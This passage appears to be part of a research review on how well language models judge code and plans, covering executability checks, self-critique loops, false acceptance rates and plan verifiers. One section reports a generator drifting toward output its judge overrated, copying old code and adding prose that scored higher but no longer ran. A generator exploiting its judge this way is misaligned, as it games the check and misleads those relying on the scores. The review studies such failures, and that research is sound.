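The next experiment gives a better count. Chen and colleagues added an executability check, which replaced the judge's score with zero whenever a program failed to run. They then also showed the judge what each program had produced: the first five rows of the table for a query, the answer for a Python program, or the word "ERROR". Discrimination accuracy changed as follows:

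| Judge | Dataset | Program only | With the check | With the check and the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | BIRD | 49.4% | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B | Spider | 58.2% | 78.7% | 83.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B | GSM8K | 62.2% | 64.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | BIRD | 64.3% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Spider | 67.0% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | GSM8K | 72.1% | 73.2% | 76.5% |

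A correct program always runs, so the check can only lower the score of the wrong program in a pair, and only if that program does not run. Every pair gained in the "with the check" column is therefore one in which the judge had preferred a program that could not run. On BIRD, the check raised CodeLlama-13B from about 133 correct pairs to 212, so 79 of its 136 original mistakes (58%) involved queries that could not run. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the stronger judge, made fewer mistakes, but a similar share of them, 59 of 96 (61%), involved such queries.

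The prompt gave both models little chance of spotting broken queries. It contained the question, the query and a worked example, but not the list of the database's tables and columns that the generator had seen. In one of the worked examples, the question is how many countries some swimmers come from. The correct query counts the values of `nationality`, while the wrong one uses `country` and ends in an error. A judge given a new query of this kind can't know which column exists. Chen and colleagues did not sort the failures by cause, so an unknown share of the 79 were mistakes that a human expert with the same prompt would also have made.

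A model can also rank a broken query above a correct one without accepting it. Judging by its macro F1, CodeLlama-13B probably gave every BIRD query the same verdict, which must have been "wrong" because the generator was usually wrong there. The model would then have accepted none of the broken queries, but scored some of them above correct ones. This does just as much harm in re-ranking, because the query with the highest score is chosen, however low that score is.

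### Why the check did little for arithmetic

On GSM8K the check raised CodeLlama-13B's accuracy by only 2.3 points, because few of its wrong programs failed to run (6%, by the same calculation as before). A typical solution assigns a few numbers to variables and does arithmetic with them, and Python will run it even when it is the wrong arithmetic for the problem.

One problem in the prompts asks for the price of a pair of boots that cost five dollars more than two pairs of heels together. The heels cost 33 and 66 dollars, so the boots cost 104. A wrong program sets the price of the boots to 50, subtracts 99 for the heels and returns −49. The program runs without error, so it passes an executability check, but the negative price is a good reason to reject it. On GSM8K, showing the result helped CodeLlama-13B by 6.1 points more than the check did. On BIRD, the result added only 0.8 points.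 Rows from an unfamiliar database probably look plausible more often than a negative price does.

The most damaging failure in the study also occurred on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues had the judge choose the best of several candidates, asked the generator to correct it, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. The loop stopped early if a score passed 0.99 or failed to improve three times in a row. CodeLlama-13B often did not write a corrected program as instructed, but copied the old one and added explanations and correction steps in English. The English shared words with the maths problem, and the judge gave these answers higher scores even though they could no longer run.

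With CodeLlama-13B judging its own work, the loop got 10.2% of the problems right, whereas a single answer from the same generator without a judge was right 39.4% of the time. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the loop reached 37.0%, partly because that model sometimes scored the first program above 0.99, which ended the loop before the generator could add any prose. Once the judges were given the check and the results, the loop scored 42.2% and 48.4%, respectively.

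This is a small case of a generator's output drifting towards whatever its judge overrates. Ten rounds of choosing the highest score led the generator to write prose, though nobody had trained it to. Chen and colleagues measured both the fall in accuracy and its near disappearance with the check. The word-overlap explanation is their interpretation of the outputs, and they did not test it separately.

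### A judge that guesses, with a filter in front

In *When Reasoning Beats Scale*, Anjum (2025) ran six small open models on the same Spider queries, with and without the check. The smallest, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), scored 49.4% without the check, which is no better than chance, and 77.8% with it.

A filter can do this for any judge, however poor. Let *p* be the judge's accuracy on its own, and let *x* be the share of pairs in which the wrong query cannot run. The filter decides those pairs correctly by itself, and the judge decides the rest. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of pair, its new accuracy is

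p′ = x + (1 − x) · p, and therefore x = (p′ − p) / (1 − p).

For TinyLlama this gives (0.778 − 0.494) / (1 − 0.494), or about 56%. The other five models give similar answers:

| Judge | Alone | With the check | Estimated share of pairs with a query that cannot run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 49.4% | 77.8% | 56% |
| DeepSeek Coder-1.3B | 50.9% | 76.3% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 51.3% | 78.5% | 56% |
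| StableCode-3B | 51.6% | 78.7% | 56% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 49.9% | 75.8% | 52% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.4% | 80.0% | 52% |

The last column is an estimate because Anjum does not report how many queries failed, but it varies little between models. If it is right, rejecting the queries that fail the check and tossing a coin for the rest would score about 77%. The best of the six models scored three points higher. The models' scores with the check therefore mostly reflect the check, which is the same for all six, and are a poor way to compare the models.

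The filter also improved the choice between candidate queries more than using a larger model did. With the filter, TinyLlama's top-scoring query was correct for 62.0% of the questions. Without it, the figure for CodeLlama-13B, which has twelve times as many parameters, was 58.5%.

The check can turn an acceptance into a rejection but not the reverse. It left macro F1 unchanged at 37.09 for five of the models, as it would if they already rejected every query. It raised macro F1 from 58.7 to 69.3 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the only reasoning model in the group, so that model must have been accepting queries that could not run.

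Like Chen and colleagues, Anjum normally left the tables and columns out of the judge's prompt. In a separate test that included them, the reasoning model's accuracy fell from 56.2% to 53.8%, in large part because the share of queries on which it gave no usable verdict rose from 6% to 19%. A model this small seems to have handled the longer prompt poorly, so the result is weak evidence of how a stronger judge would perform with the same information.

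### How often judges accept broken code

Someone who uses a judge to approve programs one at a time needs to know what share of non-running programs it calls correct.

CodeJudge-Eval could have measured how often the models of 2024 noticed that a program did not run, but Zhao and colleagues published overall scores rather than a rate for each kind of failure. Of the benchmark's 1,860 programs, 172 contained syntax errors and another 371 failed only by crashing, and the prompt offered "compilation error" as one of the possible answers. In the easiest version, the open model Mistral-Nemo was right 9.62% of the time, while a judge that accepted every program would have been right 9.57% of the time. Mistral-Nemo therefore probably accepted nearly every program, including those with syntax errors.

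Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better, but its macro F1 of 50.83 means that its F1 on the syntax-error class was at most about 70, where Python's parser would score 100. It must have missed or misclassified some syntax errors, or reported them in code that had none. These judges had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning.

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) comes closer to the question. It compares versions of the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B, one trained with execution tests as its reward and another with the verdicts of a stronger AI judge. Two judges, with 72 billion and 7 billion parameters, read the answers without running them. The study counts a problem as solved if the judge approves at least one of many attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, the judge's scores for the two models were almost the same, although running the code still showed a clear gap. One mistaken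 approval among those attempts is enough for an unsolved problem to count as solved.

The study also tests a "syntax gate", which counts an approval only if the code parses. This check needs no tests, database or safe place to run unknown code, so there is little excuse for letting a judge approve a program with a missing bracket. It would not have caught the missing columns in BIRD, because those queries can be syntactically valid SQL. The judges date from 2024, and the records are too incomplete to check whether the model files and settings in the replay matched the originals exactly.

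No published study appears to report how often the leading judge models of 2025 and 2026 accept code that fails to compile or run. The best recent evidence comes from experiments that test newer models on a related question.

#### Asking directly whether a program runs

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, asked open models whether programs in a small C-like language would run or halt with an error. They took 491 working programs and made five broken versions of each, including one that divided by zero and one that used an undeclared variable. The prompt included the language's full grammar and rules, so the models, unlike the judges of SQL, had all the information they needed. For a broken program, an answer counted as correct only if the model also named the rule the program violated.

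The table gives accuracy for one of the two ways in which the rules were written. Random answers score 16% to 18%.

| Origin of the programs | Median length | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, answering at once | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, answering at once | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, reasoning first | DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 19 lines | 55% | 92% | 97% | 98% |
| Translated by a language model | 106 lines | 44% | 88% | 95% | 97% |
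| Generated at random | 786 lines | 17% | 69% | 77% | 90% |

On programs of ordinary length, a good open model that reasons before judging rarely fails to notice that a program does not run. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B can have mistaken at most about 4% of the broken programs in the second row for working ones, since all its errors come to 3% of the total. On very long programs, even the best model was wrong one time in ten, and the 7-billion-parameter model did no better than chance.

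Marinov and colleagues also changed the meanings of familiar symbols, so that a plus sign meant subtraction, and stated the new meanings in the rules. On human-written programs, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B's score fell from 98% to 71%. They conclude that the models rely on patterns learned in training instead of applying the rules they are given. That fits the retrieval account of Kambhampati's group, but not completely, because the same model still scored 88% when entirely new symbols replaced the familiar ones, and 98% with the other version of the rules. It had more trouble ignoring familiar rules than following unfamiliar ones. Across all the models, however, new symbols lowered scores more than swapped ones.

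Across all versions of the test, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B made 822 errors on the translated programs, and 695 of them were the dangerous error of calling a broken program runnable. This is partly because there were five times as many broken programs as working ones.

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) found a similar imbalance when 14 models judged whether programs violated safety properties, such as freedom from data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once without coordination. The study counted 1,069 missed violations and 148 false alarms. The most common reason for a miss, at 44%, was that the model had not considered the input or program path that caused the violation. The counts depend partly on how many programs contained violations, so they are not error rates.

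#### When the question does not mention crashing

A model may be able to foresee a crash and still not report it. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, gave models short Python functions with an input and asked for the output. For 834 of the inputs there was no output, because the function raised an exception or never finished. The standard prompt for this test asks for a value and does not mention exceptions. Spiess and colleagues then added an instruction to report any exception, along with an example of a function that crashes. The share of these failures in which each model predicted some kind of exception changed sharply:

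| Model | Standard prompt | Prompt that mentions exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.7% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.2% | 93.7% |

Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.2 usually predicted a plausible value when a program crashed. It predicted an exception in 83% of the cases where a program looked up a missing dictionary key, but in only 5% of those where a program combined values of incompatible types. It could evidently have recognised most of the crashes, because it did so when the prompt included one more instruction and one example. All three models ran at their default settings, which can differ in how much reasoning they allow, so the small GPT-5 Nano's lead over GPT-5.2 may not reflect a difference in ability.

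Prompting models to consider crashes made one of them less accurate on inputs that ran normally. When Spiess and colleagues used a prompt that mentioned both exceptions and data types, GPT-5.2's accuracy on these inputs fell from 81.4% to 76.0%, in part because it now predicted exceptions that did not happen. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy stayed at 99.3%.

Judging a program differs from predicting its output, and a judge can answer "wrong" without breaking the format of its prompt. Still, the usual question to a judge is whether a program is correct, which doesn't mention crashing either. Asking separately whether the program runs is an easy precaution, and the effect on GPT-5.2 suggests testing this question on working programs too.

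### Judges that see the program run

The simplest remedy is to run the program and give the judge the outcome, as Chen and colleagues did. *BigCodeArena* (2025) tested this on a wider range of work, including web pages, interactive applications and plots. Judges had to predict which of two programs people preferred, and their answers were compared with about 4,700 human votes. Logs and screenshots from running the programs generally made the judges more accurate, but the accuracy of InternVL3-78B, an open model that can read images, fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. A screenshot may be harder for a judge to interpret than an error message. The votes record preference, so they also reflect qualities such as appearance that don't affect whether a program is correct.

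The judge can also be an agent that decides what to inspect or run. *When AIs Judge AIs*, a 2025 survey, describes Agent-as-a-Judge, which can check whether code compiled at intermediate stages and whether it met each of the user's requirements. According to the survey, its decisions on coding tasks differed from the majority view of human evaluators 0.3% of the time in one comparison, against 31% for an ordinary judge that saw only the final output. People rarely agree with one another that closely, so the 0.3% may compare overall totals, in which opposite errors cancel out, rather than individual verdicts. The agent also had both more evidence and more freedom to act than the ordinary judge, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of running code from that of seeing the intermediate steps.

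## Whether models can check plans

The prompt for a classical planning problem lists every action with its preconditions and effects, along with the starting state and the goal. A model judging a plan therefore has all the information it needs, whereas a model judging a database query may not know which columns exist. This makes plans a fair test of whether a model can improve its own work by criticising it, and Kambhampati's group began using them for this purpose in 2023.

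Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 randomly generated Blocksworld problems. One prompt described the rules, showed a solved example and asked for a plan. A separate prompt showed GPT-4 its answer and asked whether the plan was valid and, if not, what was wrong. GPT-4 then saw the criticism and tried again. This repeated until GPT-4 approved a plan or reached 15 rounds, and the validator VAL scored the last plan.

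With GPT-4 checking the plans, the loop solved 55 of the 100 problems, compared with 40 for a single attempt. With VAL checking them instead, the same generator solved 88. GPT-4 approved 92 of the 100 final plans, but about four in ten of those were invalid. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans, a false positive rate of 84%, and rejected one of the 55 valid ones.

### Error rates on four kinds of problem

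In 2024 Stechly and colleagues extended the test to four kinds of problem: the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the terms renamed, so unstacking a block becomes "feast" and one block "craves" another instead of sitting on it.

A separate test measured the judge outside the loop, using answers of known quality. For each of 100 planning problems, GPT-4 judged five plans: a valid one, one with an impossible action, one that could be carried out but didn't reach the goal, a random sequence of actions, and one that GPT-4 had written itself. The arithmetic and colouring sets were built in a similar way.

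| Problem | Wrong answers accepted (false positive rate) | Correct answers rejected (false negative rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 320 of 3,071 (10.4%) | 213 of 1,029 (20.7%) |
| Graph colouring | 25 of 382 (6.5%) | 113 of 118 (95.8%) |
| Blocksworld | 64 of 345 (18.6%) | 24 of 155 (15.5%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97.1%) |

GPT-4 rejected almost every proposed solution on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. Its accuracy on Mystery Blocksworld was 79.6%, but rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%. On graph colouring, its accuracy was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting everything.

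GPT-4 rejected 97% of the valid plans under the new names in Mystery Blocksworld, compared with 15% under the familiar ones, even though the prompt contained the complete rules. This is the result we would expect if language models work by approximate retrieval, as the group argues. In the first study, by contrast, GPT-4 approved too many plans.

The published Blocksworld figures are inconsistent. The published accuracy is 71.8%, but 64 false acceptances and 24 false rejections make 88 mistakes in 500 verdicts, which is 82.4% accuracy. A breakdown in the appendix adds up to 49 false acceptances instead of 64, which would put the false positive rate at 14%. None of these differences changes the comparison with the other three problems.

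#### What the loop did with these verdicts

The same paper compares several ways of using GPT-4's answers, on 100 problems of each kind:

| Problem | Single attempt | GPT-4 checks its own answers | Sound checker reports the first error | Sound checker, 15 fresh attempts, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
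| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Where GPT-4 rejected nearly all of its own correct answers, the loop ran to its limit and returned a later answer, which was usually worse. The exception was Blocksworld, where self-critique helped. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that the extra attempts may explain part of that gain. Extra attempts can't easily explain all of it, though, because they are of little use when the judge can't tell good plans from bad ones.

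Stechly and colleagues also conclude that the content of the criticism matters little if the checker is sound. Their figures support this for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, but not for Blocksworld. With VAL as the checker, GPT-4 solved 60 Blocksworld problems when the feedback was only that its plan was wrong, and 87 when the feedback identified the first faulty action. The earlier study found a smaller difference in the same direction, 74% against 86% on 50 problems. Accurate criticism seems to have helped GPT-4 on Blocksworld, which makes the quality of GPT-4's own criticism more important.

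### Why one study found 84% and the other 19%

Both false positive rates are for GPT-4 judging Blocksworld plans. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the papers used different plans, although neither paper tests this directly.

Valmeekam and colleagues scored only the last plan from each loop, which left out the invalid plans that GPT-4 had caught in earlier rounds. In 92 of 100 cases, the loop ended because GPT-4 approved the plan. The loops averaged 3.48 plans per problem, so GPT-4 must have judged about 348 plans and rejected about 248 of them before the final round. If all 248 were invalid, GPT-4 accepted 38 of 293 invalid plans, or 13%. If half of the 248 were valid, the rate would be 22%. The 18.6% from the later study falls between the two.

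The later study also included easier plans. GPT-4 accepted none of the 100 random sequences, 2 of the 100 plans that ran but missed the goal, and 30 of the 100 plans with an impossible action. It also accepted 17 (38%) of the 45 wrong plans it had written itself. The prompts differed too. The first study let GPT-4 criticise the plan in any form, while the second prescribed a format.

GPT-4 had approved about 84% of the wrong plans that came out of the loop, the rate that matters to someone using such a loop. The chance that it would approve any given wrong plan it checked was much lower.

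### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

GPT-4 often rejected faulty plans without identifying what was wrong with them, so some of its correct rejections were close to lucky guesses. Stechly and colleagues tested it on 100 Blocksworld plans that each contained an impossible action. It rejected 70 and recognised 63 as inexecutable, but it named the right action and the right unmet preconditions in only 8. Of the 40 inexecutable plans it had written itself, it rejected 25 and explained none of them correctly.

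GPT-4 rejected 98 of 100 plans that ran but missed the goal, but in 86 of those cases it failed to identify the missed goal as the problem. Most of the mistakes in these critiques were false claims about whether an action's preconditions held, such as that a block was covered when nothing lay on it, or the reverse.

In graph colouring, GPT-4 typically picked two points of the same colour and claimed that a line joined them when the graph had no such line. It did this in 72 of its critiques of the 100 correct colourings. Less often, it named a real line and got the colours wrong. In the Game of 24, it sometimes worked out that an expression equalled 24 but marked it incorrect.

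When plans were generated and checked in a loop, a false rejection discarded a good plan, and the false explanation for it then went into the next prompt as guidance.

Stechly and colleagues also tried asking GPT-4 to think step by step before giving its verdict. On Blocksworld, the false positive rate fell to 7.6%, but GPT-4 rejected 23.9% of valid plans, and the full loop solved 53 problems instead of 55. Results improved far more on the Game of 24, where the judge's accuracy rose from 87% to 99% and the loop's success rate from 3% to 32%, within six points of the loop with a sound checker. Checking a short calculation is a much smaller task than tracking blocks through a long series of moves.

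### Self-critique that follows a procedure

In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used the same kind of loop with models from October 2024. One model was again both generator and judge, with no outside checker, but the judge now had to follow VAL's procedure in text. For every action in the plan, it had to copy out the preconditions from the formal rules, say whether each one held, and then write down the resulting state.

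The main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Pro. The generator's prompt contained 16 solved examples, and the loop ran for up to ten rounds of criticism. In Logistics, trucks and planes deliver parcels, and in Mini-grid a robot crosses rooms and collects keys.

| Domain | First plan | After self-critique | With VAL as the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
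| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder set | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-grid, harder set | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

Taking a majority vote over five critiques raised the first row to 89.3%, close to the result with VAL. On the same problems, self-critique raised GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%. The smaller open model Gemma 2 27B improved slightly on Logistics and not at all on Blocksworld.

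Mystery Blocksworld stands out because GPT-4 had been useless as a judge there, while Gemini's loop did about as well with its own verdicts as with VAL's. The loop solved at most 37% of the problems because the generator rarely found a valid plan under the strange names. Bohnet and colleagues chose their own replacement words, so the problems were not identical to GPT-4's. These percentages also count solved problems and don't directly measure the judge's error rates.

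In one published transcript of the method, the goal required block 1 to be on block 4, where it already was. Gemini's third plan ended by picking block 1 up from the table, and its critique correctly marked this as an error because block 1 was not on the table. The next plan unstacked block 1 and put it straight back, which was valid but unnecessary, and Gemini approved it. Its written state at that stage listed block 3 as both clear and not clear. This contradiction did not affect the result because no later action involved block 3, but it could have in a longer plan.

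#### How much the instructions mattered

Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the judge's instructions and re-ran the loop on 1,000 Blocksworld problems. The first plan was right about 56% of the time, and the loop with full instructions raised this to 79.5%. Accuracy fell to 74.4% without the formal rules of the domain, and to 64.0% when they also removed the three-step procedure. When they asked only for a check by "chain-of-thought" (written reasoning), accuracy was 57.5%, hardly better than with no judge. Gemini also made fewer calls as the instructions shrank, from 6,100 to 3,400, so it was approving plans sooner.

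They also gave Gemini the prompts from the 2024 study. With the problem in English and a verdict in a fixed format, self-critique raised the success rate only from 18.5% to 19.2%. With formal notation and step-by-step reasoning, self-critique raised the same model's rate from 39.2% to 65.0%. Prompting therefore probably explains some of what looked in 2023 like a basic inability to check plans. The model must have mattered too, because GPT-4 had gained little on Blocksworld when asked to reason step by step.

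Accepting invalid plans remained the most common mistake, and false rejections were very rare. The loop stopped once Gemini approved a plan, so any faulty plan it approved could not be corrected. This explains why the gap between Gemini and VAL was widest, at 13 points, on the Blocksworld set with up to seven blocks.

### GPT-5 on PlanBench

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, compares an older and a newer judge on a simplified version of PlanBench's plan-checking task. The judge only had to call each plan valid or invalid. GPT-4o was right on 80.4% of the plans, and GPT-5, with reasoning effort set to low, was right on 99.6%.

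GPT-4o had a precision of 97% and a recall of 68%, so it accepted only about 3% of the invalid plans but rejected nearly a third of the valid ones. GPT-5's percentages are consistent with two mistakes in about 490 plans, accepting one of roughly 208 invalid plans and rejecting one valid plan. If so, the true rate at which it accepts invalid plans could still be as high as 2% or 3%.

This result is strong evidence against the idea that language models as such can't check plans, but weaker evidence about how GPT-5 checks them. PlanBench has been public since 2022, so GPT-5 may have trained on similar problems, and Ramani and colleagues do not break the results down by domain or plan length. A separate score for problems with unfamiliar names would test the retrieval argument much better than the overall score does. GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4o in more than one way, including that it reasons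 before it answers.

The study mainly tested a safer arrangement, in which the language model translates the plan and a conventional program judges it. GPT-5 rewrote each plan as a system of states and transitions, and its goal as a logical formula. NuSMV, an established program for checking such systems, then determined whether the formula held. NuSMV could not read 6.9% of GPT-5's translations, which left those plans undecided, and its verdicts on the rest were 95.9% accurate. If undecided plans count as failures, the method judged about 89% of plans correctly. It was less accurate than asking GPT-5 directly and took three times as long. With GPT-4o as the translator, more than a third of the plans were undecided, and the verdicts on the rest were 52% accurate.

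NuSMV presumably checked the systems it received correctly, so the errors came from the translation. The encoding also seems looser than the usual definition of a valid plan. Its formula only requires the goal to hold at some point, so a plan that reached the goal and then undid it could pass. It also treats preconditions as guards, so an action whose preconditions aren't met may have no effect, whereas VAL would reject the plan. In practice, though, the translated version usually erred by rejecting valid plans and rarely accepted invalid ones.

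This result counts against the argument that only a sound checker should decide, at least where a language model has to write the formal version first. On this test, the translation lowered accuracy by more than the checker raised it.

### What a transformer can learn to check

Experiments with particular models can't settle whether the difficulty comes from the models' training or their design. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) approached this question mathematically in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, which studies the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. They asked whether a transformer that has learned to check short plans will also check longer ones correctly, and proved that the answer depends on the structure of the domain.

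Their main example is a bag that holds coloured balls. One action puts red balls into the bag, and another removes all the red balls. In one version of the rules, nobody may add red when red is already there or remove it when it is absent. Additions and removals must then alternate, and a judge can tell whether the bag contains red by counting:

(1 if red was there at the start, otherwise 0) + additions − removals

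The result is 1 if red is in the bag and 0 if it isn't. The order of the actions and the length of the plan don't affect the result.

In the second version, adding red to a bag that already has it is allowed and changes nothing, so counting additions and removals no longer works. Starting from an empty bag, "add, remove, add" leaves red in the bag, while "add, add, remove" leaves it empty, though both contain two additions and one removal. The judge has to find the last action that affected red, which could be anywhere in the plan.

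Transformers are good at counting because they can spread their attention evenly over the whole input. Earlier researchers captured this ability in C-RASP, a small formal language whose programs count symbols and compare the totals. Under an idealised model of training, a transformer that learns a task from short inputs will handle longer ones if some C-RASP program can do the task. Transformers have tended to fail on longer inputs when no C-RASP program can do the task. Sarrof and colleagues extended the language to cover plans that are longer and contain more objects than any seen in training.

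A domain is called well-formed if every listed effect of every action changes the state, as in the first version of the bag. A transformer can provably learn to check longer plans in these domains, and in those where actions only ever add facts. There is no such guarantee for planning domains in general, and there are constructed counterexamples. Checking is harder still when the effects of actions depend on the current state. In the game Lights Out, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. To know whether a light is on, the judge must work out whether the total number of presses of that light and its neighbours is odd or even, which is another task outside C-RASP.

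Sarrof and colleagues tested the theory by training small networks, built like GPT-2, on plans of 11 to 100 actions and testing them on plans of 101 to 200. The networks gave their verdicts without writing out any reasoning. They stayed accurate on the well-formed domains. On the second version of the bag, accuracy fell as plans grew longer, and on Lights Out it was no better than chance. The researchers then rewrote Lights Out as a well-formed domain, keeping the game the same but describing it with a separate action for each combination of lit and unlit neighbours. With this description, the networks checked the longer plans perfectly.

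The theorem's limit doesn't apply to many practical domains. Of the domains in a 2023 planning competition for learning systems, 70% came with problem generators that produce only well-formed problems. Standard Blocksworld problems are also well-formed. Picking up a block, for instance, requires that the hand is empty and that the block is clear and on the table, and the action makes all three conditions false. Mystery Blocksworld changes only the names, so its problems are well-formed too. The theorem's limit therefore can't explain why GPT-4 rejected nearly every valid plan there. The fault must have been in what GPT-4 had learned, or in how the prompt made use of it.

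The positive result applies to networks trained on the domain in question, so a general-purpose model may not have learned the right method. The negative result was tested on judges that answer immediately. A judge that writes out the state after each action, as Gemini did, doesn't need to search for the last effective action, because it has already written down the latest state. This may be why the written procedure helped so much more than a general request to reason.

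### Longer plans, ordinary language and pictures

The tests of general-purpose models described so far used textbook domains and mostly short plans. In one collection that Bohnet and colleagues used, the best solutions have 3 to 20 actions. None of these studies tests a model as recent as GPT-5 on plans of a hundred actions, or gives separate results for such a model in a domain that is unlikely to have been in its training data. The theorem gives a reason to expect that judges will struggle with long plans in some domains, but only if they answer without writing anything down first.

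Plans in ordinary language are also hard to check because they may have no exact list of preconditions. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GNNVerifier*, studied plans that break a user's request into a series of calls to software tools, such as a web search followed by a purchase. GPT-4o wrote a plan, reviewed it and revised it once. The researchers tried both a general request to refine the plan and a more specific check of each step against the user's request. The table shows the share of plans that matched the reference answer exactly.

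| Type of request | Original plan | After general review | After step-by-step review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday services | 72.8% | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Multimedia editing | 49.6% | 48.4% | 50.7% |
| Machine-learning tasks | 34.2% | 31.2% | 34.0% |
| Larger mixed set of tools | 36.8% | 30.8% | 26.5% |

Review by the model alone lowered the score in seven of these eight cases, but the steep fall on everyday services is hard to interpret. GPT-4o connected the tools differently after the review, though it chose almost the same ones and the score for tool choice stayed at 97%. Two errands can often be done in either order, and an exact match with one reference plan would count the other order as wrong. The experiment also measures the revised plans, so it can't show whether GPT-4o's verdicts were wrong or whether it correctly found faults but repaired them poorly.

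A household robot also has to check whether its last action worked. *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks in a simulated household. An agent planned up to five actions at a time. For about 40% of its actions, it wrote down what it expected to happen, for example that the robot would pick up a pear from the left counter. After each of these actions, Qwen3.6-Flash, a model that can read images, compared the expectation with a picture of the scene. If the two did not match, the agent dropped the remaining actions and made a new plan.

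Two people labelled 300 of these comparisons by hand. The judge was right in 202 of the 232 easy cases (87%), where the action had failed and the expected change was missing from the image. It was right in 44 of the 68 hard cases (65%), where the action had succeeded and the judge had to recognise its effect. With so few hard cases, the true figure could be from about 53% to 75%. The published precision and recall fit these counts exactly if every failed action was a mismatch and every successful one a match. In that case, the judge missed 13% of the failures and raised false alarms on 35% of the successes.

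Most of the difficulty seems to come from reading the picture. In two text-based environments, where the simulator describes the result in words, a language model made few or no mistakes when judging the same kind of comparison. A simple measure of similarity between the two sentences did almost as well.

The household judge still helped. With it, the agent scored 59.5 out of 100 for progress on its tasks, compared with 48.9 when it carried out its batches unchecked and 58.1 when it planned one action at a time. A false alarm only made the agent plan again. But this judge had a much narrower job than VAL. It checked each action after the agent had carried it out, so it could approve every step of a plan that would never reach the goal.

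## What size, fine-tuning and reasoning change

GPT-5 checked plans almost perfectly, while GPT-4o rejected nearly a third of the valid ones. But the two models differ in training, use of reasoning and probably size. To find out which of these differences makes a model a better judge, researchers have to compare models that differ in only one of them. Few experiments do exactly this, but some come close.

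### Size and fine-tuning in 2024

Chen and colleagues tested the open model CodeLlama at 7 and 13 billion parameters as a judge, along with fine-tuned versions of both sizes and two OpenAI models. The judges saw each program without its output and answered with a single token.

| Judge | Spider: accuracy | Spider: macro F1 | BIRD: accuracy | BIRD: macro F1 | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
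| CodeLlama-7B | 54.0% | 37.1 | 44.6% | 46.7 | 48.6% | 38.7 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 37.1 | 49.4% | 46.7 | 62.2% | 38.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B, fine-tuned | 62.4% | 60.3 | 52.4% | 46.7 | – | – |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 69.7% | 67.2 | 62.1% | 46.7 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 47.3 | 64.3% | 35.7 | 72.1% | 49.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5% | 54.9 | 76.2% | 50.1 | 93.8% | 91.1 |

Accuracy here means discrimination accuracy, so guessing gives 50%. On the two SQL datasets, the larger CodeLlama scored only four or five points higher than the smaller one. It got 17 more pairs right out of 409 on Spider and 13 more out of 269 on BIRD, where the larger model was still no better than guessing. On the maths programs in GSM8K, it scored almost 14 points higher over 1,238 pairs, so size clearly helped there.

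GPT-4-Turbo did best on all three datasets, but OpenAI has not published its size. It scored 93.8% on maths programs and 76% on SQL. Part of the difference is probably because the SQL judges never saw the list of tables and columns, whereas a maths problem contains everything needed to work out the answer.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one particular task. The SQL datasets supplied correct queries, but Chen and colleagues also needed wrong ones. They split the training questions in two and collected wrong queries for each half from a model trained on the other half. They then trained each CodeLlama to answer "Yes" to the correct queries and "No" to the wrong ones, going through the data once. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They could not fine-tune on GSM8K in the same way because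 its training problems came without programs.

Fine-tuning helped more than moving from a 7B to a 13B model. The fine-tuned 7B model beat the untuned 13B model on both SQL datasets, and the fine-tuned 13B model matched GPT-3.5-Turbo. Much of the gain came from better ranking of queries that could not run, which an executability check catches anyway. On Spider, the 13B model ranked about 47 more pairs correctly after fine-tuning, but only about 20 more when the tuned and untuned models both had the check.

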